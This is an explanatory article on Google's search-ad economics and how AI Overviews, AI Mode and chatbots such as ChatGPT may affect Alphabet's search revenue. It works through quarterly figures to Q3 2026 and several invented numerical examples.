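# Can Google's search revenue keep growing as people turn to AI chatbots?

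## How Google turns a search into revenue

Google funds its free search engine by selling ads that appear with the results. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports the revenue from these ads under "Google Search & other" ("Search and other"). This line also includes ads on Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store, while YouTube ads are reported separately. In the second quarter of 2026, Search and other brought in $63.3 billion, a little over half of Alphabet's total revenue of $119.8 billion (Alphabet, 2026).

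Since late 2022, people have been able to ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT many of the questions they once typed into a search box. Google began placing AI-written answers above its own links in 2024. How these changes affect its revenue depends on the steps between a search and an advertiser's payment.

### From a query to a payment

A query is a search or question that a user enters. "Car insurance quote" is a commercial query because it suggests that the user may buy something, so advertisers bid to appear beside the answer. Insurers tell Google in advance which search words interest them and the most they will pay for a click, which is their bid. Google runs an auction for every search just before the results page loads. It holds a separate auction for each ad location, so the ads above the results come from a different auction than the ads further down.

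Google orders ads by a score called Ad Rank, so the highest bid does not always win. The score combines the bid with the quality of the ad and the page it links to, the user's location and device, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. Quality includes the expected click-through rate, which is the chance that a user who sees the ad will click on it. The click-through rate matters because the advertiser pays only for clicks. A $20 bid on an ad that one viewer in a hundred clicks is worth 20 cents to Google each time the ad appears, while a $5 bid on an ad that one viewer in ten clicks is worth 50 cents.

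The winner usually pays less than its bid. Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, a help page for advertisers, gives a simplified example in which five advertisers with Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5 compete for up to four places above the results. Google requires a minimum rank of 40 for those places, so only the top two advertisers get one, and the other two places stay empty. The advertiser with 80 pays just enough to beat 50. The advertiser with 50 pays just enough to beat the minimum of 40, because no eligible competitor ranks below it. Below the results, where the minimum is 8, the advertiser with 30 pays enough to beat 10, the advertiser with 10 pays enough to beat 8, and the advertiser with 5 does not appear.

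We can turn these ranks into dollars if we assume that Ad Rank is the bid multiplied by a quality score. Suppose the top two insurers both bid $10, and their quality scores are 8 and 5. The first needs a rank of just over 50, which costs it about $6.25 a click. The second needs just over 40 and pays about $8, so the better ad gets the better place at a lower price. Real auctions are more complicated. Google says that an advertiser far ahead of its competitors may pay more in return for greater certainty of winning, so rivals further down the page also influence the price.

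If the user clicks on the first ad, the insurer owes Google about $6.25. If the user follows an unpaid link or leaves without clicking anything, Google earns nothing from the query. Google now groups text ads under a single "Sponsored results" label, with a control that lets users hide them.

Google does not keep all of the $6.25 either, because it pays browser makers, phone makers, mobile carriers and partner sites for bringing it users and ad space. Alphabet counts the advertiser's whole payment as revenue and records what it pays these partners as a cost, called traffic acquisition costs. These costs came to $16.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 19.8% of advertising revenue, though that figure includes the large share of ad money that Google pays to outside websites in its advertising network.

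### Why most queries carry no ad

Google says it shows no ads on most searches. Some queries, such as how far away the Moon is, give advertisers no reason to bid. Others attract bids, but no ad is relevant enough or ranks high enough to appear.

The best available figure for the monetised query share, the share of all queries on which Google shows at least one ad, dates from December 2020. In *How Google Search ads work*, Kantak (2020), then a Google vice president for ads, wrote that 80% of searches over the previous four years had no ads at the top of the results. Fewer than 5% had four text ads there. The 80% figure implies a monetised query share of roughly 20%, and probably somewhat more, because it counts pages with ads only lower down as having none. This estimate rests on data that is six years old and predates every AI feature in Search, so it indicates little more than the order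 of magnitude.

The share also changes over time. In April 2020, as the pandemic spread, users saw 40% fewer top text ads per search than a year earlier. Kantak attributed the drop mainly to advertisers cutting their budgets and users searching less for things to buy. The share can also rise. AdExchanger's *Google Shakes Off Its Troubles And Outperforms On Revenue Yet Again* describes how AI Max, an AI tool that matches ads to searches, was putting ads on queries that advertisers had not reached before.

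Revenue also depends on the mix of queries. Search Engine Journal reported that informational searches, in which the user wants to learn something, rose from 60% of American searches in the second quarter of 2025 to 65% a year later. Navigational searches, in which the user types a site's name to reach it, fell on Google from 22.9% to 16.4%, which could account for the whole increase. The figures don't show a drop in the share of commercial queries that would hurt advertising.

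Some commercial queries are worth far more than others. Search Engine Land's *20 most profitable Google queries revealed during antitrust trial* reproduces an exhibit from the US antitrust case against Google that ranks search terms by their US revenue in one week of September 2018. The top six were, in order, "iPhone 8", "iPhone 8 plus", "auto insurance", "car insurance", "cheap flights" and "car insurance quote". Sellers can afford to pay a lot for a click on these searches because the purchases are expensive or the customer may keep the contract for years. The exhibit is too heavily redacted to show how concentrated the revenue is. Still, if ads appear on about a fifth of queries, that fifth earns nearly all the revenue, and Google could lose a great many of the other queries without an immediate fall in revenue.

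### The revenue identity

These steps combine into one equation:

**revenue = queries × monetised query share × paid clicks per monetised query × cost per click**

Paid clicks are user engagements with ads on Google's own properties. Cost per click is the average charge for one engagement, calculated by dividing click-driven revenue by paid clicks. Multiplying the last three terms of the equation gives revenue per query. The equation only approximates "Search and other" revenue, because that line includes revenue from clicks on Gmail or Maps ads that did not come from a search query.

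Public figures allow a rough estimate of each term. Google (2025) put its volume at more than 5 trillion searches a year. Its "Search and other" revenue was $104.9 billion in the first half of 2025, an annual rate of about $210 billion, or at most about 4 cents per search. If a fifth of searches carry ads, each of those earns about 21 cents. The advertising trade site PPC Land reported data from the web-traffic firm Datos showing that 2.1% to 2.3% of American desktop searches early in 2026 led to a paid click. That would mean one paid click for about every nine searches with ads, and a little under $2 in revenue per click. These last two numbers could be well off, because the click rate excludes mobile phones, where about two-thirds of searches take place, and the estimate applies an American rate to worldwide revenue.

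Because the terms multiply, a fall in one can hide behind a rise in another. Take an invented search engine whose users begin to ask many more questions, most of them with no commercial purpose:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000 million | 1,200 million | +20% |
| Monetised query share | 20% | 18% | −10% |
| Paid clicks per monetised query | 0.10 | 0.10 | none |
| Cost per click | $2.00 | $2.00 | none |
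| Revenue | $40.0 million | $43.2 million | +8% |
| Revenue per query | 4.0 cents | 3.6 cents | −10% |

If queries rise by 20% while revenue per query falls by 10%, total revenue still grows by 8%. With that much query growth, revenue per query could fall by as much as a sixth before total revenue stopped growing. But if query growth then slows to 5% a year while revenue per query keeps falling by 10% a year, total revenue shrinks by 5.5% a year.

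*Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow* (Forrester, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, use of AI Mode, Google's conversational form of Search, grew faster than the revenue it brought in. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google gave this as one reason its search revenue grew more slowly.

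### AI Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary that Google places on an ordinary results page, usually above the links. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that AI Overviews appeared on about 43% of queries by July 2026, while its competitor Semrush estimated 48% (Search Engine Roundtable, *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing*, 2026). Google can sell ads in the summary and on the rest of the page.

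AI Mode goes further by replacing the ordinary results page with an AI answer and letting the user ask follow-up questions. Google opened it to American users in May 2025 and expanded it globally that October. In its first year the number of AI Mode queries more than doubled every quarter, and the average query was three times as long as a traditional search, according to Google data summarised by PPC Land (2026). Google can learn more about what the user wants from a long query, but long queries also leave fewer links and fewer obvious places for an ad. By mid-2026 AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users, and Google had combined it with AI Overviews into what its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called "one seamless Search experience" in AllMind's transcript of the second-quarter earnings call. The merger makes it harder for outsiders to tell the two products apart.

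A chatbot is a stand-alone AI assistant. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in 2023. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users by the time of Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The app is separate from Search, and Google counts revenue from subscriptions to the most capable Gemini models separately from Search revenue.

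### Queries lost to rivals and queries replaced inside Google

AI can reduce Google's search revenue in two ways. A user may take a question to ChatGPT, and Google then earns nothing from it. Or the user may ask it in Google's AI Mode or Gemini app, where it may earn less than on an ordinary results page. Both are called cannibalisation, because they replace searches that earn money with uses that earn less or nothing. Incremental queries, which nobody would have made on Google without the new AI feature, can offset this loss.

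The totals alone are not enough to separate these effects. In the invented example, all 200 million extra queries may have been incremental, adding $3.2 million to the $40 million that the original 1,000 million still earn. But the totals would be the same if users made 300 million queries in a new AI feature, at 2.4 cents each, and 100 million of those replaced ordinary searches worth 4 cents each. The engine would lose $1.6 million through replacement and gain $4.8 million from incremental queries, again bringing revenue to $43.2 million. If the 100 million replaced searches had gone to a rival instead, the engine would have lost the full $4 million they earned, and revenue would have been $40.8 million, still slightly more than in the first year. Revenue can therefore grow despite real losses, and a company that replaces its own searches may be limiting those losses.

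Google's lost revenue also depends on which queries move to chatbots. Google loses almost nothing that day when a student takes an essay question to ChatGPT, but it may lose several dollars when a driver compares insurers there. A count of lost queries is a poor measure of lost revenue unless it separates commercial queries from the rest.

Pichai told investors on the same call that AI Mode was increasing the total number of search queries. Google had earlier said that AI Overviews raised usage by more than 10% in the United States and India for the types of queries that show them. These statements are about the number of queries, and don't show how many of the new ones are commercial or how much the replaced ones would have earned.

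### What Alphabet discloses and what it withholds

Alphabet reports "Search and other" revenue in dollars every quarter, but it gives paid clicks and cost per click only as percentage changes from a year earlier. It can publish these changes later than the headline results. The earnings release for the third quarter of 2026 left out both measures, which appeared in the longer regulatory filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

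The changes in paid clicks and cost per click together account for revenue growth. In the second quarter of 2026, paid clicks rose 13% and cost per click rose 3%, which implies revenue growth of about 16% (1.13 × 1.03 ≈ 1.16). This matches the reported 17% after allowing for rounding. But the change in paid clicks combines the first three terms of the identity. Paid clicks could have risen 13% because queries grew 13% and paid clicks per query stayed the same, or because queries grew 25% while paid clicks per query fell by about 10%. These would be very different businesses, but they can't be distinguished using the figures Alphabet regularly reports.

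An outsider would need a regular count of queries to separate them, but Alphabet does not publish one; the figure of 5 trillion was a rare exception. The company also does not regularly publish the share of queries that earn revenue, or report revenue from AI Overviews or AI Mode separately. In its filing for the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet attributed the growth in Search and other revenue to more queries, more spending by advertisers and better ad formats and delivery, but did not say how much each contributed.

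Even the published measures need careful interpretation. Alphabet periodically revises how it counts paid clicks. Cost per click is an average over all countries, devices and kinds of ad, so it can fall when clicks grow fastest in countries where ads are cheap, even if no advertiser pays less than before.

### What would count as sustainable growth

Sustainable growth here means revenue that keeps rising without depending on one-off gains or on price rises that advertisers will not accept. A favourable swing in exchange rates is a one-off gain. Putting ads on a kind of page that never had them is largely one too, because it raises the monetised query share only until every suitable page has ads.

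The value of a click to the advertiser limits how much Google can charge for it. Suppose the insurer that bid $10 makes $400 on each new customer before advertising costs, and one click in forty produces a customer. Each click is then worth $10 to the insurer. At $6.25 a click, the insurer does well and Google has room to charge more, but above $10 the insurer loses money on every click and will sooner or later cut its bid. If AI answers send it better-informed visitors, so that one click in thirty produces a customer, a click becomes worth about $13 and Google can sustain a higher price. A rising cost per click is therefore hard to interpret without evidence of what advertisers gain from those clicks.

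## What Alphabet has reported since 2025

Alphabet's search revenue has grown year over year in every quarter since the start of 2025. Growth rose from about 10% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% a year later, then slowed to 12% by the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Google's queries grew faster than at any time in the previous five years.

| Quarter | Search and other revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Paid clicks | Cost per click | What executives said about queries |
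|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $50.7bn* | about 10%* | about +3% for the half-year* | about +7% for the half-year* | Growing (implied by the July 2025 call) |
| Q2 2025 | $54.2bn | 12% | as above | as above | Overall and commercial queries still growing |
| Q3 2025 | $56.6bn | 15% | +7% | +7% | Both growing faster than in Q2 |
| Q4 2025 | $63.1bn | 17% | no separate figure | no separate figure | More usage than ever before |
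| Q1 2026 | $60.4bn | 19% | about +12%* | about +6%* | At an all-time high; commercial queries growing |
| Q2 2026 | $63.3bn | 17% | +13% | +3% | Usage at an all-time high during the World Cup |
| Q3 2026 | $63.35bn | 12% | +8% | +4% | Fastest yearly growth in five years |

An asterisk marks an estimate worked out from other published figures. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the regulatory filing for the third quarter of 2025, reports search revenue of $161.5 billion for the first nine months of the year. Subtracting the second and third quarters leaves $50.7 billion for the first. Paid clicks rose 4% over the nine months but 7% in the third quarter alone, which implies growth of only about 3% in the first half. Cost per click rose 7% both over the nine months and in the third quarter, which implies about 7% in the first half too.

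The same method gives estimates for the first quarter of 2026. In Alphabet's latest filing, Rijo found that paid clicks rose 11% and cost per click rose 4% over the first nine months. Given the second- and third-quarter figures, paid clicks must have risen about 12% in the first quarter and cost per click about 6%. These increases compound to roughly the 19% growth that Alphabet reported. Each estimate could be off by a percentage point or two because Alphabet rounds its percentages. There are no separate click figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 because Alphabet's annual report covers the full year.

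In the first half of 2025, higher prices contributed more than twice as much to growth as extra clicks did, but a year later most of the growth came from clicks. Growth from clicks is easier to sustain, though some of the extra clicks may not come from searches. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, described better-targeted ads in Maps and in Discover, a feed that users see without typing a query.

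The statements about queries are harder to use than the revenue figures because executives give no growth rates. A record number of queries is also weak evidence, because a service that grows every year sets a record even if it grows by only 1%. In the table, only the statements for the third quarter of 2025, when growth picked up from the quarter before, and the third quarter of 2026 describe a change in the pace of growth. Analysts have asked for more detail. In April 2026, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked Schindler how much of Search's strength came from changes in how people shop and how much from new tools for advertisers. Schindler spoke of an "expansionary moment" for Search but did not say how much came from each.

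### What the 2025 figures suggested

Chatbot use grew quickly in 2025. According to Datos data cited by The Daily Upside, chatbots accounted for about 5.6% of internet searches in June, roughly double their share a year earlier. Google's Gemini app had 450 million monthly users in July 2025, 650 million in October and 750 million by February 2026. If these conversations had mostly replaced Google searches, some sign of it should have appeared in Alphabet's results.

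The results showed growth instead. In Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai said that overall and commercial queries were still growing, and that AI Overviews were now increasing the types of query that show them by over 10% worldwide. In October, in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), he said that growth in both overall and commercial queries had sped up, largely because of AI Overviews and AI Mode. The effect of AI Overviews was reported to be stronger among younger people, the group one might expect to leave for chatbots first. Search revenue growth rose from 12% in the second quarter to 15% in the third and, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), 17% in the fourth.

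This is good evidence against a collapse. Advertisers pay Google for each click on a search ad, so if shoppers had left in large numbers in the spring of 2025, revenue would have suffered that quarter unless Google had quickly replaced them. Retail and financial services also contributed most to growth in the second and third quarters of 2025, and retail was particularly strong in the fourth. Retailers, banks and insurers buy many of the most valuable clicks, so a large loss of commercial searches should have hurt those categories early.

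Exchange rates made the acceleration look larger than it was. Alphabet earns a little over half its revenue outside the United States, and when the dollar weakens, the same sales in euros convert into more dollars. In the third quarter of 2025, exchange rates added $1.3 billion to Alphabet's total revenue, or about 1.5 percentage points of growth. Over the first nine months they added only $0.3 billion, so they must have reduced revenue by about $1.1 billion in the first half, or 0.6 points. Alphabet does not publish the effect on Search separately. If it was the same as for the whole company, search growth without currency effects rose from about 11.5% in the first half to 13% in the third quarter, which is less than half the acceleration in the reported figures.

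Growth in queries also doesn't show that Google lost none to chatbots, because it is a net figure and can speed up even as losses rise. Suppose a search engine handles 100 queries in the first year. In the second year, it gains 12 from new features and new users and loses 5 to chatbots, so the total grows by 7% to 107. In the third year, it gains 18 and loses 8, so the total grows by 9% to 117. Everything Pichai reported in 2025 is consistent with this pattern.

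Revenue is even less sensitive to lost queries, since most of them carry no ads. Schindler also said in October 2025 that AI Max, the ad-matching tool, had "unlocked billions of net new queries" for advertisers in a single quarter. Revenue from those queries could have made up for commercial queries lost elsewhere. The price of a click was also rising by 7% a year at the time, so paid clicks could have fallen by 6% without total revenue shrinking.

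The 2025 figures therefore show that any revenue lost to chatbots was smaller than all of these gains combined, but the loss could still be substantial. Search revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $7.2 billion higher than a year earlier, and nobody outside Google can tell whether it would have been $7.5 billion or $10 billion higher without chatbots.

### The third quarter of 2026

Alphabet published its third-quarter results on October 28, 2026. Total revenue rose 25% to $127.6 billion, mostly because cloud computing revenue doubled, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue from Search and other grew 12% to $63.35 billion, which was just under half of Alphabet's revenue, compared with 55% a year earlier. The 24% fall in net income had little to do with Search. It happened because Alphabet's shareholdings in other companies lost value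 after large gains the year before.

Pichai told investors that AI investments were driving query growth, which had reached its highest yearly rate in five years. He also said the Gemini app had reached a billion users. Use and revenue had risen together for a year, so until then investors could treat growing use as a sign of growing revenue.

Alphabet's shares fell after its revenue missed analysts' forecasts. Inside IT's *Alphabet verfehlt Umsatzerwartungen* (2026) reported an initial drop of about 9% and noted that AI search was not yet very lucrative. On October 29 the Class A shares closed down 12.6% at $283.82, their worst day since the company went public in 2004. Rijo's *Is AI Mode doomed?* (2026) put the loss in market value at $482 billion.

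If Search had kept growing at its second-quarter pace, it would have brought in about $66.1 billion in the quarter, $2.7 billion more than it did. The market value lost was almost 180 times that difference, so investors must have lowered their expectations for many later quarters too. But Alphabet's filing of the same day also listed more than $1 trillion in future commitments, including contracts for chips, servers and electricity. Investors who doubted that this spending would pay off had a reason to sell regardless of what they thought of Search. The fall in the share price measures how surprised investors were, so it is poor evidence of how many searches Google is losing.

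The slowdown came entirely from slower growth in paid clicks. They rose 8%, compared with 13% in the second quarter, while cost per click rose 4%, compared with 3%. Together, the 8% and 4% increases imply revenue growth of about 12%, consistent with the reported 12.0%.

In July, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, warned analysts that the third quarter would face a harder comparison because search growth had begun to accelerate in the third quarter of 2025. She also expected exchange rates to go from helping slightly to hurting slightly (PPC Land, 2026). In October, Google added that it earns less from searches in AI Mode than from ordinary ones. Forrester considered all but one of Google's reasons for the slowdown temporary.

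Analysts knew about the comparison and the currency swing three months ahead and could allow for both in their forecasts. Alphabet still missed those forecasts, which suggests that something else also went wrong or that one of the two effects was larger than analysts had assumed.

### The stronger quarter a year earlier

A yearly growth rate depends on the starting quarter as much as on the latest one. If revenue jumps in one quarter and then stays on its new path, growth looks high for a year and drops once the starting quarter also includes the jump, even though business has not worsened. Comparing each quarter with the one two years earlier reduces this problem, because the starting quarter then predates the jump.

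| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over one year | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| Growth over two years | about 31% | about 31% | 28% |

Search revenue grew by 28% from the third quarter of 2024, when it was $49.4 billion, to the third quarter of 2026, an average of a little over 13% a year. Two-year growth slowed from 31%, but by much less than the one-year rate. If two-year growth had stayed at 31%, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $64.6 billion, up 14% on the year. The harder comparison can explain a fall in annual growth from 17% to about 14%, a little more than half of the slowdown. It doesn't explain the rest, which is worth roughly $1.2 billion in revenue.

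Quarter-to-quarter changes suggest a gap of about the same size. Search revenue rose 4.4% from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, from $54.2 billion to $56.6 billion. Between the same quarters of 2026 it rose 0.1%, from $63.27 billion to $63.35 billion. This measure doesn't depend on the previous year's results, so the harder year-over-year comparison doesn't explain the flat quarter. But 2025 may be a misleading standard, because growth picked up sharply in that year's third quarter. In 2024 the increase between the same two quarters was about 2%. A similar increase in 2026 would have produced $64.5 billion, again a little over $1 billion more than Google earned.

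The harder year-earlier comparison explains more of the slowdown in paid clicks. Click growth fell from 13% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third. But clicks had grown by only 3% or 4% in the second quarter of 2025, if that quarter was typical of the half-year, and by 7% in the third. Growth over two years therefore barely slowed, from 16–18% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 16% in the third.

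The strong quarter a year earlier does not explain why revenue growth slowed while query growth rose. Query growth had also sped up in the third quarter of 2025, so both measures faced a harder comparison in 2026, which was a reason for both to slow. Query growth instead rose to its highest rate in five years.

The 2026 World Cup may have made query growth look stronger in both the second and third quarters, but it is not an obvious reason for revenue to weaken between them. Pichai said that search usage reached a record during the tournament, which ran from June 11 to July 19. People looking up scores and kick-off times give advertisers little to bid for, so the tournament could have raised queries without adding much revenue. However, its 39 days were split almost equally between the two quarters, and revenue grew by 17% in the second quarter.

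The harder comparison will affect Alphabet's yearly growth rate until the third quarter of 2027. Over the next three quarters, Alphabet will be comparing its results with quarters in which search revenue grew by 17%, 19% and 17%, which are harder comparisons than the 15% it faced in the third quarter of 2026.

### Exchange rates

Exchange rates added about one percentage point to Alphabet's total revenue growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, three points in the first quarter of 2026 and one point in the second. Search revenue grew 17%, 19% and 17% in those quarters, and subtracting the same amounts leaves about 16% in each. The apparent peak in early 2026 was largely an effect of the weaker dollar.

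Ashkenazi expected exchange rates to reduce growth slightly in the third quarter. If they reduced it by half a point, search growth without currency effects was about 12.5%, down from 16%. Exchange rates would then explain about 1.5 points of the slowdown from 17% to 12%, leaving 3.5 points unexplained by currency. This is approximate because the currency figures cover all of Alphabet, and Search may have a different mix of countries from the cloud business.

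These 1.5 points can't be added to the effect of the harder comparison because the two overlap. The third quarter of 2025 was strong partly because the dollar had weakened by then. Comparing growth over two years avoids most of the double counting. Exchange rates added about two points to two-year growth in the second quarter of 2026 and about one point in the third, so they account for about one of the nearly three points by which it slowed. That is around $0.5 billion of the missing $1.2 billion.

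Exchange rates held back Google's revenue in the third quarter, but they did not cause the slowdown in paid clicks. When the euro weakens, a click that costs a German advertiser €2 brings Google fewer dollars, but it still counts as one click. A currency effect should therefore change cost per click but not the number of paid clicks. In the third quarter, growth in paid clicks fell by five percentage points, while cost per click grew faster than before despite the currency effect. Without that effect, cost per click would have risen even more, perhaps by 4.5%, compared with 2% in the second quarter.

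### AI Mode

After accounting for the harder comparison and exchange rates, about $0.7 billion of the slowdown remains unexplained, or a little over 1% of the quarter's search revenue. Because of rounding in the growth rates and currency effects, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about $1.5 billion. The estimate also assumes that two-year growth would otherwise have held steady. Better advertising tools might have raised it, in which case AI Mode, or whatever else was responsible, reduced revenue by more than this estimate.

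AI Mode had just over 100 million monthly users in July 2025, all in the United States and India, and passed a billion worldwide within a year. Advertising came later. In February 2026, Schindler said that Google was still in the early stages of experimenting with ads in AI Mode, for instance by placing them below the AI answer. Google expanded AI Mode ads to ten more countries only in the week of the share price fall, after the quarter had ended.

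Google says that AI Mode weighed on search growth. This suggests that AI Mode is replacing some searches that would have earned more, because lower earnings per query reduce revenue only when that happens. Pichai's earlier statement that AI Mode brings in additional queries can also be true, because a feature used by a billion people will replace some searches and add others.

A small shift from ordinary search to AI Mode could account for the remaining $0.7 billion. Suppose a commercial search in AI Mode earns half as much as an ordinary one. Google would then lose $0.7 billion if searches that normally earn $1.4 billion, about 2% of a quarter's search revenue, moved to AI Mode.

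AI Mode could have caused a sudden slowdown in search revenue in the summer of 2026, even though it was already growing rapidly in late 2025 and early 2026, when underlying search growth held at 16%. Something that doubles every quarter stays small for a long time. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI Mode replaced 0.25% of searches, by value, in the third quarter of 2025, and that this share then doubled every quarter. It would have reached 2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4% in the third. If AI Mode earned half as much as the searches it replaced, the loss would have been about 0.1% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, too small to notice, and 2% a year later. Half of that 2% would have been added in the latest quarter alone.

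They also show why investors might care more about this reason than about the others. Exchange rates and comparisons with a strong previous year stop affecting the yearly growth rate after a while, but replacement by AI Mode will keep holding back revenue growth for as long as AI Mode's share of commercial searches rises and its searches earn less than regular ones. Google can reduce that difference in earnings by selling more ads in AI Mode.

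The evidence for AI Mode's role is still indirect because there are no separate figures for it. The evidence consists of Google's own explanation and the part of the slowdown in paid clicks that remains unexplained, which could have other causes. Weaker demand from advertisers, for example, could also slow paid clicks, but it would probably weaken the price per click too, and that did not happen.

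### Revenue per query under two assumptions

Revenue per query fell in the third quarter of 2026 if queries grew by more than 12%, and rose if they grew by less. Alphabet did not report how fast queries grew, so the table below assumes one rate above 12% and one below it, as illustrations rather than estimates.

| Q3 2026, change on a year earlier | If queries grew 10% (assumed) | If queries grew 20% (assumed) |
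|---|---|---|
| Search and other revenue | +12% | +12% |
| Revenue per query | +1.8% | −6.7% |
| Paid clicks per query | −1.8% | −10% |
| Cost per click | +4% | +4% |

If queries grew 10%, a search that earned 4 cents a year earlier would now earn slightly more, because the higher price per click would outweigh a small fall in ad clicks per query. If queries grew 20%, it would earn about 3.7 cents. Ad clicks per query would fall at any rate of query growth above 8%.

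Query counts may no longer measure what they used to. In February 2026 Pichai said that a significant portion of AI Mode queries lead to a follow-up question. Someone who once typed "best running shoes" and read three websites may now ask AI Mode four questions in a row. If Google counts each as a query, the number of queries quadruples, though the user still wants one pair of shoes and will probably buy it from one advertiser. Revenue per query would then fall steeply while revenue per purchase stayed the same. A fall in revenue per query is therefore less worrying if it comes from longer conversations than if it comes from shoppers seeing fewer ads before they buy.

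Growth in revenue per query must have dropped by about four points or more between the second and third quarters, even though the rate of query growth is unknown. Query growth rose to a five-year high in the third quarter, while revenue growth fell from 16.8% to 12.0%. The currency swing could explain perhaps 1.5 points of the drop. Growth in revenue per query must also have been lower than in the third quarter of 2025, when revenue grew by 14.5% on slower query growth. Google was still earning more from Search than a year before, but each additional query was bringing in less than it had during the acceleration of 2025.

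## Do chatbots reduce the number of Google searches?

Google's query count has kept growing since ChatGPT appeared, but it might have grown faster without chatbots. One view is that chatbots replace searches, because people would otherwise have typed most of their chatbot questions into Google. Another is that chatbots mainly attract requests that nobody would have sent to a search engine, such as rewriting a letter, and may even prompt extra searches by raising new questions. Both views can be partly true of the same person.

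### Two early warnings

Google handles the great majority of searches, and its queries were still growing in 2025. Growth had picked up further by the third quarter of 2026. The research firm Gartner (2024) was wrong about Google when it predicted in February 2024 that traditional search engine volume would drop 25% by 2026 because chatbots were becoming "substitute answer engines".

Gartner's forecast is easiest to defend if "traditional" search means only searches that return a plain page of links. The volume of those may well have fallen by a quarter, since AI Overviews now appear on almost half of Google's results pages, but people still make the searches that show AI Overviews on Google. Search Engine Journal objected early on that the forecast assumed search engines would not change. It also argued that chatbots were too expensive to replace search, because an AI answer cost about ten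 times as much as an ordinary search and a $20 monthly subscription still limited users to 40 queries every three hours. The argument about expense now looks weak, because ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by the summer of 2025.

The second warning came in May 2025, when Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in the US antitrust case against Google. Cue said that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the month before for the first time in 22 years, and he blamed AI (Fortune, 2025). Alphabet's shares fell 7.5%, which cut its market value by roughly $140 billion, according to press estimates cited by MLex, a legal news service. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple's devices and platforms.

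The technology writer Siegler argued that both companies could be right. Someone who switches from Safari to Google's app reduces the Safari count but not the number of queries from Apple devices. Search Engine Land's *Google searches in Apple’s Safari fall for first time in 22 years* pointed out that Google's statement never mentioned Safari. Google also gave no details to support its reply, as Heise's *Fewer searches with Google in Safari* noted, so it may have been referring to a different period from Cue's single month.

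Both companies also had incentives that could have influenced their statements. Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year to be Safari's default search engine, and the court was deciding what to do about such deals. The analyst Evans (2025) observed that Cue therefore had a motive to describe the market as already competitive. Google had the same motive in court, but it also needed to reassure its investors.

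Google's search revenue kept growing in the quarter that began with the month when Safari searches fell, and it grew faster in the next three quarters. If AI caused the drop in Safari searches, the effect was too small or too confined to one browser to stop Google's growth. Cue offered no evidence beyond the timing that AI was the cause.

### What people ask ChatGPT

The most detailed account of chatbot use is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that researchers at OpenAI and Harvard published in September 2025. They used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025. Requests for information made up 24% of messages, up from 14% a year earlier.

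That would be about 600 million information-seeking messages a day, equal to a little over 4% of Google's almost 14 billion daily searches (5 trillion a year). The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, reports that 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to carry out a task, and 11% expressed something without asking for either. Counting every message in the first group raises the figure to about 9% of Google's volume. If each of these messages had replaced one Google search, ChatGPT would have taken between about 4% and 9% of Google's potential volume in mid-2025.

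One chatbot message does not correspond to one Google search. In MediaPost's example, a Google user might type "best project management software", while a ChatGPT user describes a remote team of 12 that keeps missing deadlines and asks how to change its weekly meeting. Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, compared ChatGPT prompts with its database of 27 billion search keywords. Search Engine Land reports that between 65% and 85% of the prompts matched none of them. The data came from American users between October 2024 and February 2026.

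This supports the expansion account, but less strongly than it seems to. Before ChatGPT, that team's manager might have searched for "how to run a weekly team meeting" and then made two or three related searches. So a prompt that matches no keyword can replace several searches. But a ten-message conversation may replace only one, and a request to shorten an email replaces none.

ChatGPT has since grown to nearly 900 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's work on ChatGPT for consumers, said ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached roughly one-fifth of Google's volume. OpenAI counts each question for which ChatGPT searches the web and excludes those it answers without searching,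 such as the definition of a term. *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that Fry gave no source for the Google figure, and that Microsoft's chief executive had put Bing's market share at about 3% in 2023, after more than a decade of effort.

One-fifth of Google's volume would be about 2.7 billion searches a day, more than all the messages ChatGPT received daily in July 2025. Fry also said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months, presumably meaning weekly users. If they each send as many messages as users did in 2025, the total is about 4.3 billion a day, and nearly two-thirds would have to trigger a web search. Semrush found that prompts per session rose 50% in late 2025. If messages per user rose as much, the required share falls to a little over 40%. Fry's figure is possible, but only if people now use ChatGPT quite differently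 than they did in 2025. Southern (2026) noted in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that web traffic data give a different picture.

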